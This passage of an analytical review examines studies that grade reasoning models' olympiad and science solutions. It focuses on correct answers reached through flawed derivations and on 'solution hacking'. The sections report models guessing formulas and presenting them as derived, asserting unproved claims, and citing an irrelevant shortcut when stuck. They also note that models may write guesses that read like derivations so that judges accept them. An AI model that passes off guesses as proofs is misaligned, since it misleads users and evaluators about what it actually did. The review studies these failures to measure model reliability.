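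In a geometry question about two rectangles, the points D, E, C and F lie on one line. The annotators faulted all four models for not considering other orders of the points, though many readers would assume the points lie in the order the question names them. Without that objection, GPT-5-thinking would have three flawed solutions instead of four.

A third question is how many pairs of positive real numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is one pair, a = ½ and b = 1. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. A standard proof applies this to each bracket to show that the left side is never smaller than 32ab and equals it only for that pair. Claude found the pair by trial, tried some other values without success and stated that it was the only one. GPT-5-thinking overlooked a case in which a denominator could be zero, and o4-mini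 made an error in a substitution.

o4-mini's figure needs particular caution. It often wrote such short solutions that the annotators struggled to judge them, even though Mang and colleagues had set its reasoning effort to high. Some of its 12 flawed solutions may therefore reflect sound reasoning that it did not write down.

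## Expert reviews of reasoning models on olympiad problems

Mathematical olympiads award marks for proofs, so even when a problem asks for a number or a list of functions, contestants have to show that their answer is right and that there is no other. In three studies from 2025, readers with a background in contests or advanced mathematics graded reasoning models' solutions this way. The share of solutions they judged flawed ranges from about 8% to 100%, partly because the studies differ in how hard the problems were and how much proof they required.

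### Half of the correct answers in MathOlympiadEval

*Right Is Not Enough* presents MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 contest problems with one written solution for each. The solutions come from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, two open-weight reasoning models whose training rewarded correct final answers. Of the problems, 58 ask for a proof and 146 ask for an answer. The answer problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, an Nvidia dataset with problems from the Art of Problem Solving website.

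A program first checked the final answers. Mathematics graduate students with long contest experience then judged the reasoning, using the result of that check and the official solution. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Each label went through three rounds of review, each by a different annotator. These reviews should have caught many mistakes, but the paper reports no rate of agreement.

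| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Sound derivations | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46.2% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42.3% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50.4% |

Of the 117 correct answers, 59 (50.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 60%) rested on flawed derivations, close to the 51.8% that ProcessBench found on Omni-MATH. All 13 correct IMO answers rested on flawed derivations, though with so few solutions the true share could be as low as 75%. The results are not split by model.

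The paper's introduction incorrectly gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws. In the results table, 57.7% is the share of correct-answer solutions from that source that are sound. The flawed share is therefore 42.3%, or 46.4% of all 56 solutions if wrong answers also count as flawed. The introduction also treats the figure as evidence that flawed solutions contaminate training data, but the methods section describes solutions that the researchers generated for the dataset's problems, so the figure doesn't directly measure the solutions that come with the dataset.

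### What the annotators objected to

The annotators gave each flawed solution one of five main error types: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies. Among all flawed solutions, including failed proofs and solutions with wrong answers, 59.8% were labeled logical fallacies and 34.1% guessing, which leaves about 6% for the other three types. "Logical fallacy" also covers bad reasoning that fits no other type, so the label is little guide to how serious a flaw is.

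The paper includes ten solutions with correct answers and flawed derivations. They are illustrations rather than a random sample, but they show that "flawed" can refer to a wide range of faults. In about half, the main fault is a missing argument.

One of the Chinese problems concerns a function f with f(0) = 1008 that satisfies two inequalities for every real x:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

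The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumes that f is quadratic, which is not given in the problem, then solves for the coefficients and gets 504, the correct answer. A proof takes only a few lines. Applying the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adding the results gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). The second inequality gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5), so f(x + 4) − f(x) must equal 2(x + 1). Applying this equation repeatedly from x = 0 gives f(2016).

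Other solutions are much worse. In a triangle ABC with AC > AB, the bisector of the angle at A meets BC at D, and E is the foot of the perpendicular from B to AD. Given AB = 5, BE = 4 and AE = 3, the task is to find ED multiplied by (AC + AB)/(AC − AB). The model places A at (0, 0), E at (3, 0) and B at (3, 4), and sets AC = x. When it calculates the position of D, it uses 0 instead of 4 for the y-coordinate of B. This puts C on the line AD, which flattens the triangle. The model gets 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) and claims that this equals 3 because x is greater than 5, although it equals 3 only when x = 0.

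The correct answer is still 3. With the right height for B, C is at (3x/5, −4x/5) and ED is 3(x − 5)/(x + 5), so the product is 3 for every x above 5. The published explanation gives only the last simplification as an error, so the annotators may have missed the first error, the wrong coordinate, though they were right to reject the solution.

Another solution adds the roots of an equation as 1 + 5 + 9 + 6.19, which is about 21, but gives the total as approximately 12, the reference answer. The roots of the equation as printed do add up to about 21, but the equation looks like a garbled version of one whose roots add up to 12. The model probably remembered the answer or worked it out in reasoning that does not appear in the solution.

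At least one rejection looks too harsh. In the problem, an intelligence station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses A in week 1, and the problem asks for the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly states that the probability of A in any week is a third of the probability that the station did not use A the week before. It calculates the values week by week and gets the correct answer, 61/243. It then tries to verify the result with a general formula that has a sign error, makes a second sign error when substituting n = 7, and gets 61/243 again. The annotators called this a doubly flawed derivation, but the model had established the answer before it used the formula, and most graders would deduct no more than a point.

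### Almost no sound derivations on the IMO shortlist

A larger study of IMO-level problems, *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It used the 455 problems on the IMO shortlists from 2009 to 2023, the pools from which each year's contest problems come. Seven evaluators, each a former national olympiad medallist or someone who had or was working towards a relevant PhD, labelled solutions from five reasoning models as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their team lead reviewed the labels and discussed borderline cases, but the paper reports no agreement rate.

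Most shortlist problems ask for a proof. For the problems with a definite final answer, Mahdavi and colleagues report the percentage of each model's answers that were correct and the percentage of those correct answers that came with a fully correct solution. They don't give the counts, so the last two columns of the table are a reconstruction, using the smallest whole numbers that fit both percentages.

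| Model | Answer accuracy | Flawed share | Correct answers (smallest fit) | Sound among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 100% | 12 of 19 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 85.7% | 14 of 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 100% | 7 of 16 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 100% | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| o1 | 30.8% | 87.5% | 8 of 26 | 1 |

If these counts are right, only 3 of 48 correct answers had a sound derivation, so 94% were flawed. The actual counts could be multiples of these, but probably not large multiples, because the models do not seem to have each attempted all 455 problems. Mahdavi and colleagues report that 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were correct, and no whole number out of 455 rounds to 3.8%. The three percentages published for DeepSeek-R1 fit a total of 104 solutions, of which 4 were correct, 7 partially correct and 93 incorrect.

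The small samples weaken the comparison between models. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest answer accuracy but no sound derivations, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini. On the reconstructed counts, that difference is only two solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still cites these rates as evidence and gives them next to the figure of 455 problems, which makes the sample look much bigger than it probably was.

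The evaluators also recorded the type of each fallacy. Across all problems, the invented step was the most common type for four of the five models. On problems with a final answer, the models more often generalised from a few examples or found the answer by trial and error.

A typical example is a solution to the first problem of the 2019 IMO, which asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model tries functions of the form f(n) = kn + c and correctly finds f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c. It then dismisses all other functions on the grounds that they lead to "more complex conditions". Ruling them out is the main part of the problem, although it isn't hard. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b), and setting a = 1 gives f(f(b + 1)) = f(2) + 2f(b). Replacing b with b + 1 in the first equation and comparing it with the second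 shows that f(b + 1) − f(b) is half of f(2) − f(0). This difference is the same for every b, so f has the form kn + c.

### When the prompt asks for a proof

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs by six reasoning models for *The Open Proof Corpus* and had 13 judges mark them as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. Most of the corpus consists of proof problems, but one part was meant to test how final answers relate to proofs. It contains 112 problems from four 2025 contests that ask only for final answers: AIME and contests run by Brown, Stanford, and Harvard with MIT. For this part, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with correct final answers, generating new ones where necessary, and gave the judges the resulting 438.

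Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracies on these problems, but the quality of their proofs differed. When a solution also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%. The paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers contain a correct proof. Read literally, this means 40.5% have flawed proofs, which doesn't fit a drop of almost 30%. The 59.5% is more likely the share of all problems for which o3 gave both a correct answer and a valid proof. In that case, between 30% and 33% of o3's correct answers have flawed proofs, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share is 8% or 9%.

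Two models that look the same on an answer-only leaderboard differ by a factor of more than three in how often their correct answers lack a valid proof. This difference is far too large for grading noise to explain. Two judges graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Since 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, chance agreement would be about 51% and Cohen's kappa about 0.80, compared with 0.34 for DeepMind's raters on grade-school solutions. The comparison somewhat favors these judges because their corpus includes many plainly failed proofs.

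Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the agreement rate that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs and accepted 5% of flawed ones, Gemini's measured flawed share of 8% would correspond to a true share of about 3%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that judges accept flawed proofs more often than they reject sound ones. In that case, the true share could be higher than 8%.

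The flawed share rose with difficulty here too, and geometry had the highest share of the four main topics. Across the whole corpus, the judges again saw models generalise from simple cases. They also found an invented step that only Gemini 2.5 Pro used. In more than 15 solutions, it cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, a geometry problem, at points where it appeared to be stuck. These solutions often had nothing to do with geometry. In a problem about contestants queueing outside a restaurant, for example, it cited "the argument from the ISL 2004 G8 solution notes".

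### Full-proof standards on answer-only tasks

An olympiad grader expects a complete proof, but a model asked only for an answer may sensibly leave most of the proof out. If so, a high share of derivations marked flawed could reflect only this difference in task. Contest students also take shortcuts on fill-in-the-blank questions, where assuming that an unknown function is quadratic saves time and earns full marks.

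Olympiad marking is strict about omissions. A grading template printed in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives 7 out of 7 points only to complete and fully rigorous solutions. A solution with small gaps in logic can still get 6 points, but one with an unjustified claim cannot. Solutions lose no points for wrong attempts that are later discarded. University graders can be equally strict. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and automatic grading of university-level proofs, an expert gave half marks to proofs about graphs that did not state that the graph must be connected.

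The objection that models were not asked for a proof mostly fails for the Open Proof Corpus, and it does not explain why some of o3's proofs fell short there. The prompt stated that human judges would grade the work, required "a proof, not a proof outline", and prohibited skipping computation steps. It also instructed the models to admit when they could not prove something. The judges were fairly lenient. They accepted any solution worth at least 5 points out of 7, which allowed for a small calculation mistake, a missed edge case that is easy to handle, or a skipped step that needs little thought. They rejected solutions that left out heavy algebra or claimed a pattern without proving it.

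o3 may still have been able to fill some of the gaps. Judges were instructed to assume that a model can't derive a non-obvious step if it calls that step trivial. This rule is reasonable for grading because the model was warned beforehand, but it counts a terse style as inability.

The objection applies more strongly to MathOlympiadEval. Its researchers wrote their prompts to get complete reasoning steps, and for problems with a final answer they asked for a detailed solution as well as the answer. But they don't print the prompt, and asking for a detailed solution is weaker than asking for a proof that rules out every alternative. At least one of the Chinese problems is a fill-in-the-blank question.

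Guessing accounts for 34.1% of all flawed solutions. If the proportion is the same among the 59 flawed solutions with correct answers, about 20 of them are guesses, and accepting those would lower the flawed share from 50% to 33%. The proportion is probably higher among correct answers, because the 34.1% also covers proof problems, which have no final answer to guess, so the flawed share could fall further. Some of the "logical fallacies" are also omissions. One solution to an IMO problem shows that a number with exactly two different prime factors can't have the required property, then says that "similar contradictions arise" for all the remaining cases.

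However, a solution classed as a guess can contain an invalid step as well as omit a proof. One problem asks when (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The model correctly answers that this happens only for n = 0, and the annotators classed its solution as a guess because it only tests a handful of values. But it also rules out some of these values on the grounds that the greatest common divisor of the two factors is not a perfect square. That test is invalid because 2 and 8, for example, have greatest common divisor 2, yet their product is 16, a perfect square.

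A solution to an IMO problem about a functional inequality also contains an invalid inference, although the model had room to give a valid argument. The model concludes that a ≥ d from a + b ≥ c + d and c ≤ b. If a = 1, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 3, both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, too, the fallacies that were more common on answer problems than on proof problems fit the objection: the models used a few examples or some trial and error in place of a general argument. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models wrote something false. But the general argument is supposed to be what makes shortlist problems hard, so a solution that finds the right functions without ruling out the others has done only the easy part, regardless of the prompt.

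The graders mostly did not grade the models' long reasoning, which could contain arguments missing from the written solutions. MathOlympiadEval stores the reasoning and the written solution separately, and its solutions average about five steps and never exceed 13, so the labels almost certainly describe the written solution. OpenAI's models don't show their reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues could see the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, and they suspected that solutions often proposed a method without justifying it because the models had trouble selecting which calculations to include. The reasoning of some of these models may therefore have been better than their written solutions. The grades are still valid for the written solutions, which are all a student or colleague would normally read.

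In a later experiment on prompt wording, reported in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models contest problems with final answers and counted a solution only if it had the right answer and a complete justification. Telling the models to be brief lowered the median model's score by 5.5 percentage points, and a stronger version of the instruction lowered it by 10.9. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. Petrov and colleagues attribute the losses to models skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof. Since the models and problems stayed the same, prompt wording alone could plausibly change the share of solutions a study finds flawed by ten points or more.

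### Newer models

The models in the three 2025 studies are now well behind the best ones. Petrov and colleagues tested 13 newer models on 382 problems, most of them from demanding proof contests. For the main results, they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, instead of human graders. It checked each final answer and then whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

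GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 72.0%. Petrov and colleagues do not report answer accuracy separately, but the pass rates limit how many correct answers could rest on flawed derivations. If GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right, 6.6% of its correct answers failed the second check, and if it got some wrong, the share is lower. The maximum for GPT-5.4 is 13.7%. For weaker models, the maximum is too high to be informative.

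The checker accepts slightly too many solutions, so these ceilings may be a few points too low. Petrov and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4's judgment of the full proof on 200 random solutions and settled the 17 disagreements by hand. The checker had accepted a solution with an important step missing in 10 of them and rejected a good solution in 3.

The same 200 solutions give a rough estimate of how often correct answers rest on flawed proofs across all 13 models. Checking only the final answer agreed with GPT-5.4's grade of the proof in 73.0% of cases. A solution with a wrong answer almost never has a correct proof, so nearly all of the other 27% must have a right answer and a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected. The models passed both checks 54% of the time on average. If the sample was typical, about 81% of its answers (54% plus 27%) were correct, and a third of those rested on proofs that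 GPT-5.4 rejected. The grades come mostly from one model, since people read only the disputed cases, but the estimate suggests that newer models as a group still often reach correct answers through flawed proofs on hard problems, while the best of them rarely do.

Human grading of the newest models has moved to problems without a final answer to compare. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME and the Harvard–MIT contest, which makes these contests useless for ranking the leading models. The platform's human judges reviewed the grades for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where every problem calls for a proof, and found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. Those grades measure proof writing directly, but they don't measure how many of GPT-5.5's correct AIME answers come with a sound derivation.

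## Shortcuts behind correct answers in 2026 models

A model can reach a correct answer without stating anything false and still skip the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this *solution hacking* in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for it in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, written by eleven models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. People labelled 300 of the solutions. A panel of language models, tuned and tested on those labels, judged the rest, so most of the published figures come from the panel's judgments.

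### Three tests for a shortcut

A solution is a hack, by definition, if its final answer is correct but at an essential step it replaces the targeted reasoning with a shortcut that experts would not accept for that problem. A valid method that differs from the reference solution is fine. Ren and colleagues apply the definition through three questions:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
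- Does the method avoid the targeted skill, or does it exercise that skill in another way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Whether a technique is legitimate or a hack depends on the problem. Trying out possible roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility. Citing an established theorem is also fine, but asserting as "known" a formula that the solution should derive is a hack.

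In one case, a model had to find a closed formula for a sequence that refers to its own terms. It listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and suspected that these were the multiples of some fixed number, rounded down. The tenth term, 16, suggested a number near 1.6, so the model guessed the golden ratio, about 1.618. But the model's ten terms also fit the multiples of exactly 1.6, rounded down. The two rules first differ at the 13th term, where 1.6 gives 20 and the golden ratio gives 21.

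Another model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula for the maximum as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to all 1,038. The solution does not rule out a longer tour. Sometimes the guess is explicit, as when one model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it.

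### Six consecutive primes

The example Ren and colleagues chose for their main text is much more debatable. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model takes the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and concludes that the primes must be close to it. It tests the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplies candidate runs of six until one gives N. A smaller version of the problem is to find three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root is just over 10, the primes around it are 7, 11 and 13, and their product is 1,001.

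Ren and colleagues call this a hack because a local search replaces the number-theoretic derivation they expected but don't spell out, and because the model verifies only that its candidate matches the product. The best argument for their view is probably that the search requires little beyond arithmetic. A model that can do it may fail on a product whose prime factors are far apart, so the correct answer is weak evidence of skill in number theory.

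The solution is still a sound derivation. N is a product of exactly six primes, and a whole number has only one prime factorisation. If six whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to N, they must be those six primes, since a composite number among them would give N more than six prime factors. A matching product therefore proves the answer, even if the model was careless about testing primality. The solution passes the third test, and Ren and colleagues allow candidate testing when it is the accepted method and the check is conclusive. The word "consecutive" also seems intended to let the solver estimate the size of the primes and look nearby. An annotator following ProcessBench's instructions would have no wrong step to mark.

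Of the 405 mathematics solutions that the panel flagged, it classed 44.0% as guessing a formula, 24.7% as guessing an answer, 9.1% as numerical search and 7.2% as enumeration. Accepting every search and enumeration as valid would therefore remove only about a sixth of the flags. These categories are rough, however. When an earlier version of the judge and a human expert both flagged a solution, they agreed only weakly on the type of shortcut, with a kappa of 0.21.

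### What the experts labelled

The 300 labelled solutions come from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 101 are for mathematics problems from HLE and IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Eight mathematicians with PhD-level expertise split the labelling of those 101, and other experts labelled the physics and chemistry solutions. The experts did not know how the automatic judge had rated a solution.

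Only one expert labelled each solution, then rechecked the labels to correct mistakes. Without a second expert's labels, there is no measure of how often experts would disagree. That is a serious gap because the labels depend on a judgement about what each problem was meant to test. The experts marked some cases as borderline.

Ren and colleagues found hacks in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, but they deliberately oversampled suspicious solutions, so this figure does not estimate how common hacks are. Hacks were too rare and unevenly distributed for a random sample to contain enough of them. The researchers therefore screened a larger collection with an early automatic judge, then aimed for 17 flagged and 17 unflagged solutions from each model in each subject.

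The published rates for mathematics fit 39 hacks among 51 flagged solutions and 7 among 50 unflagged ones. Half of the pool was therefore flagged, compared with about 31% of all mathematics solutions from the same three models. Giving the two groups their natural weights produces a lower figure:

0.31 × 39/51 + 0.69 × 7/50 ≈ 33%

Ren and colleagues make the same kind of correction but calculate it separately for each model, which may be why they get a different figure, about 37%. Both figures are better estimates than 45.9%, but they cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers.

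### A judge made of three models

For the main counts, Ren and colleagues used a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They gave these judges the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. They refined the judges' instructions on 180 of the expert labels and kept the other 120 for a single final test, in which the majority vote matched the expert label 75.0% of the time.

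Agreement with the experts was 75.4% across all labels and 79.6% in mathematics. A grader that called every solution clean would have agreed with them about 65% of the time overall and 54% in mathematics. Kappa, estimated from the published rates, is about 0.45 overall and 0.59 in mathematics, which is respectable for a judgment that is hard to make consistently.

Some of the mistakes happen because a judge accepts a claim without checking it. One model's solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a certain number to be prime, but the number was 23² × 1,867. The early judge accepted the claim, while the expert found the factorization by doing the arithmetic.

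No model judges its own solutions. When one of the three panel members (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the solution, the other two must both object before it counts as a hack. For the remaining eight models, two objections out of three are enough. Solutions by panel members are therefore harder to classify as hacks, which probably makes those three models look better than they should in comparisons with the rest.

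### All solutions or correct answers

Ren and colleagues found that hacks rise from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. In mathematics alone, the figures are 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. The easy mathematics problems come from the two lowest levels of MATH, where models answered 99.5% correctly and the panel flagged one solution in 200.

The headline figures measure the share of all solutions, right or wrong, in which models take shortcuts. The definition requires a correct answer, but the panel isn't told whether the answer is correct, so it also flags wrong answers that the model guessed. Models often guess when they can't solve a problem, and on hard problems most guesses are wrong. The figures therefore don't measure how many correct answers rest on shortcuts.

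The mix of models also affects the rise, since the two harder tiers include GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference. With only the strongest version from each model family, the figures still rise, but less steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

Ren and colleagues also report the share of hacks among correct answers. The table covers the competition and HLE problems in all three subjects.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers |
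|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
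| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

The share of correct answers that rely on shortcuts ranges from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Apart from the weakest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, the table shows no clear trend, although Ren and colleagues write that the share grows steeply as models weaken. For example, GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-5.5 but has a slightly lower share. The GPT-4.1 figure is also based on very few solutions. Its percentages are consistent with 15 shortcuts among 34 correct answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 62%.

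Models differ greatly in how often they take a shortcut when stuck. Of the problems each model did not solve cleanly, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a shortcut on 24% and GPT-4.1 on 64%, but only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were correct about as often as its unflagged ones.

The table mixes subjects, and shortcuts in physics rarely reach the right answer. On the competition and HLE mathematics problems alone, the three panel members together answered 52.8% correctly, and 41.8% both correctly and without a flagged shortcut. The flawed share of correct answers is therefore about 21%. Among all answers to these problems, including incorrect ones, the share of hacks is 32.4%.

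The grading of final answers was unusually lenient. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference answer, and the grading instructions list 981 and 979 as a match. That tolerance is reasonable for a physics measurement, but if the correct answer to a counting problem is 981, then 979 is wrong and its derivation almost certainly contains an error. The original benchmark might therefore have rejected some of the mathematics answers that were counted as correct.

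Ren and colleagues also had a language model check individual steps, as in ProcessBench, in 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions with correct answers. It flagged errors in 85% of the hacked solutions, so most of them also seemed to contain a faulty step. It also flagged errors in 53% of the clean ones. Some of those flags are surely wrong, but clean solutions may still contain errors, because "clean" means only that the model solving the problem attempted the intended work. A flawed solution can also contain a valid argument for its answer, as did all but two of the 24 flawed physics solutions with correct answers that Yeadon and colleagues found.

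### The lower-bound claim

Ren and colleagues describe all their shares as lower bounds because the panel misses more hacks than it falsely reports. On the expert-labelled solutions, it missed 40 of 103 hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). It flagged 32.4% of all 293 solutions, while the experts flagged 35.2%.

That undercount depends on how common hacks are in the pool. Let p be the true share of hacks, m the fraction of hacks that the panel misses, and f the fraction of clean solutions that it wrongly flags. Then:

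measured share = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

The panel counts too many hacks whenever f(1 − p) is greater than mp, which happens when:

p < f / (f + m)

At the error rates above, the share of solutions the panel flags would equal the true share of hacks at about 30%. If hacks made up 10% of the solutions, the panel would flag about 21%, and if there were none, it would still flag 17%. Most of the models' flagged shares among correct answers are below 30%, so they would be overestimates at these error rates.

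For mathematics, the break-even point is higher, at about 41%. This estimate assumes 11 missed hacks out of 45 and 9 false alarms among 53 clean solutions, which fit the published rates. At those error rates, the panel's 38.3% for competition mathematics would correspond to a true share of about 36%, and its 41.3% for HLE mathematics would be almost exactly right.

The panel's error rates can't be the same everywhere, though. Judges find little to object to in clean solutions to easy problems, and the panel flagged only 2.2% of them, so its false-alarm rate there must be about 2% or less, rather than 17%. Gemini's 8.2% among correct answers is also below 17%, so the false-alarm rate must be lower there too.

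The selection of the 300 solutions favoured those that an early judge had flagged, so the clean ones probably look more suspicious than usual and the hacks are probably easier to spot. If so, the panel's false-alarm rate on ordinary solutions is below 17% and its miss rate is above 39%. Both differences also make an undercount more likely, because they lower the break-even point.

The claim may well be true for all solutions taken together. Correcting for the selective sampling raised the early judge's mathematics figure from 31% to about 37%, which supports the claim. But finding more misses than false alarms in this pool doesn't prove it. The claim is weaker still for correct answers, because Ren and colleagues give no separate error rates for them. The 21% for mathematics is best treated as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

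### Successive versions of the same models

Ren and colleagues compared versions within three model families on 289 problems from all three subjects to see whether newer models take fewer shortcuts. A single judge from outside each family scored all of its versions, which avoids the panel's uneven voting rule. Each family had a different judge, so the rows of the table can't be compared with each other.

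| Family | Versions, oldest first | Flagged, all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The GPT and Gemini figures fall with each version, although the last drop for each is small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus improved sharply up to version 4.7, then got worse in 4.8, which also solved fewer problems. Ren and colleagues report this reversal with every judge they tried.

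Shortcut rates in two pairs of models differ less among correct answers than among all solutions. In the eleven-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 took shortcuts in 38.2% of all solutions and Opus 4.7 in 20.9%, but among correct answers the rates were 23.7% and 21.2%. Most of the extra shortcuts in Opus 4.8 led to wrong answers. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 35.7% to 22.0% among all solutions but rose from 19.0% to 21.0% among correct answers.

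The voting rule probably makes the figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.7 somewhat too low, which could hide an improvement. GPT-5.5 also solved more than twice as many problems as GPT-5.2, so the problems it solved presumably include harder ones. Still, the newer GPT models clearly guess less often, but there is no sign in these data that GPT-5.5's correct answers are more likely to have proper derivations than GPT-5.2's.

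### Telling the models not to take shortcuts

The standard prompt asks the model to solve the problem step by step, show its full reasoning and give a final answer. It doesn't ask for a proof or mention shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tested four stricter prompts on the three panel members:

- Ban-list: the prompt prohibits numerical search, unjustified enumeration, and guessing patterns, formulas or answers.
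- Necessity: an answer earns no credit unless the reasoning proves that it is the only possible one.
- Guardrail: the prompt explains that grading depends on how the model obtains the answer, but allows exhaustive enumeration where that is the intended method.
- Pre-commit: the model must name its method before it starts, then mark each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model say that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. The table gives the results for mathematics. Its last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

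| Prompt | Answer accuracy | Correct and not flagged | Abstained | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.8% | 41.8% | 0% | 21% |
| Ban-list | 48.5% | 42.9% | 15.2% | 12% |
| Necessity | 48.1% | 42.7% | 18.1% | 11% |
| Guardrail | 51.5% | 44.6% | 15.0% | 13% |
| Pre-commit | 44.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 8% |

Across all three subjects, the pre-commit prompt lowered answer accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3% and raised abstentions from zero to 22.5%. The share of solutions that were correct and not flagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues argue that if the shortcuts had hidden real ability, forbidding them would have increased the number of proper derivations. Because most of the lost points became abstentions instead, they conclude that those points did not reflect successful reasoning.

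That seems right for the hardest problems, but less so for competition mathematics, where the necessity prompt raised the share of correct, unflagged solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. On some of those problems, the models could apparently produce a derivation but didn't do so without the prompt. The guardrail prompt lowered the flawed share in mathematics from 21% to 13% while reducing answer accuracy by only 1.3 points, so asking for sound solutions seems worthwhile.

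Strict instructions can also reduce the number of good solutions. With the pre-commit prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's answer accuracy across the three subjects fell from 51.0% to 34.8%, and its share of correct, unflagged solutions fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of correct, unflagged solutions fell only slightly, from 43.2% to 42.6%.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The standard prompt offers no option to abstain, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from adding that option rather than from banning shortcuts. The stricter prompts also roughly describe what the judges look for, so some of the decline in flagged shortcuts could come from models writing guesses that read like derivations. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their early judge was prone to accepting such text.

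### Process scores from a formula

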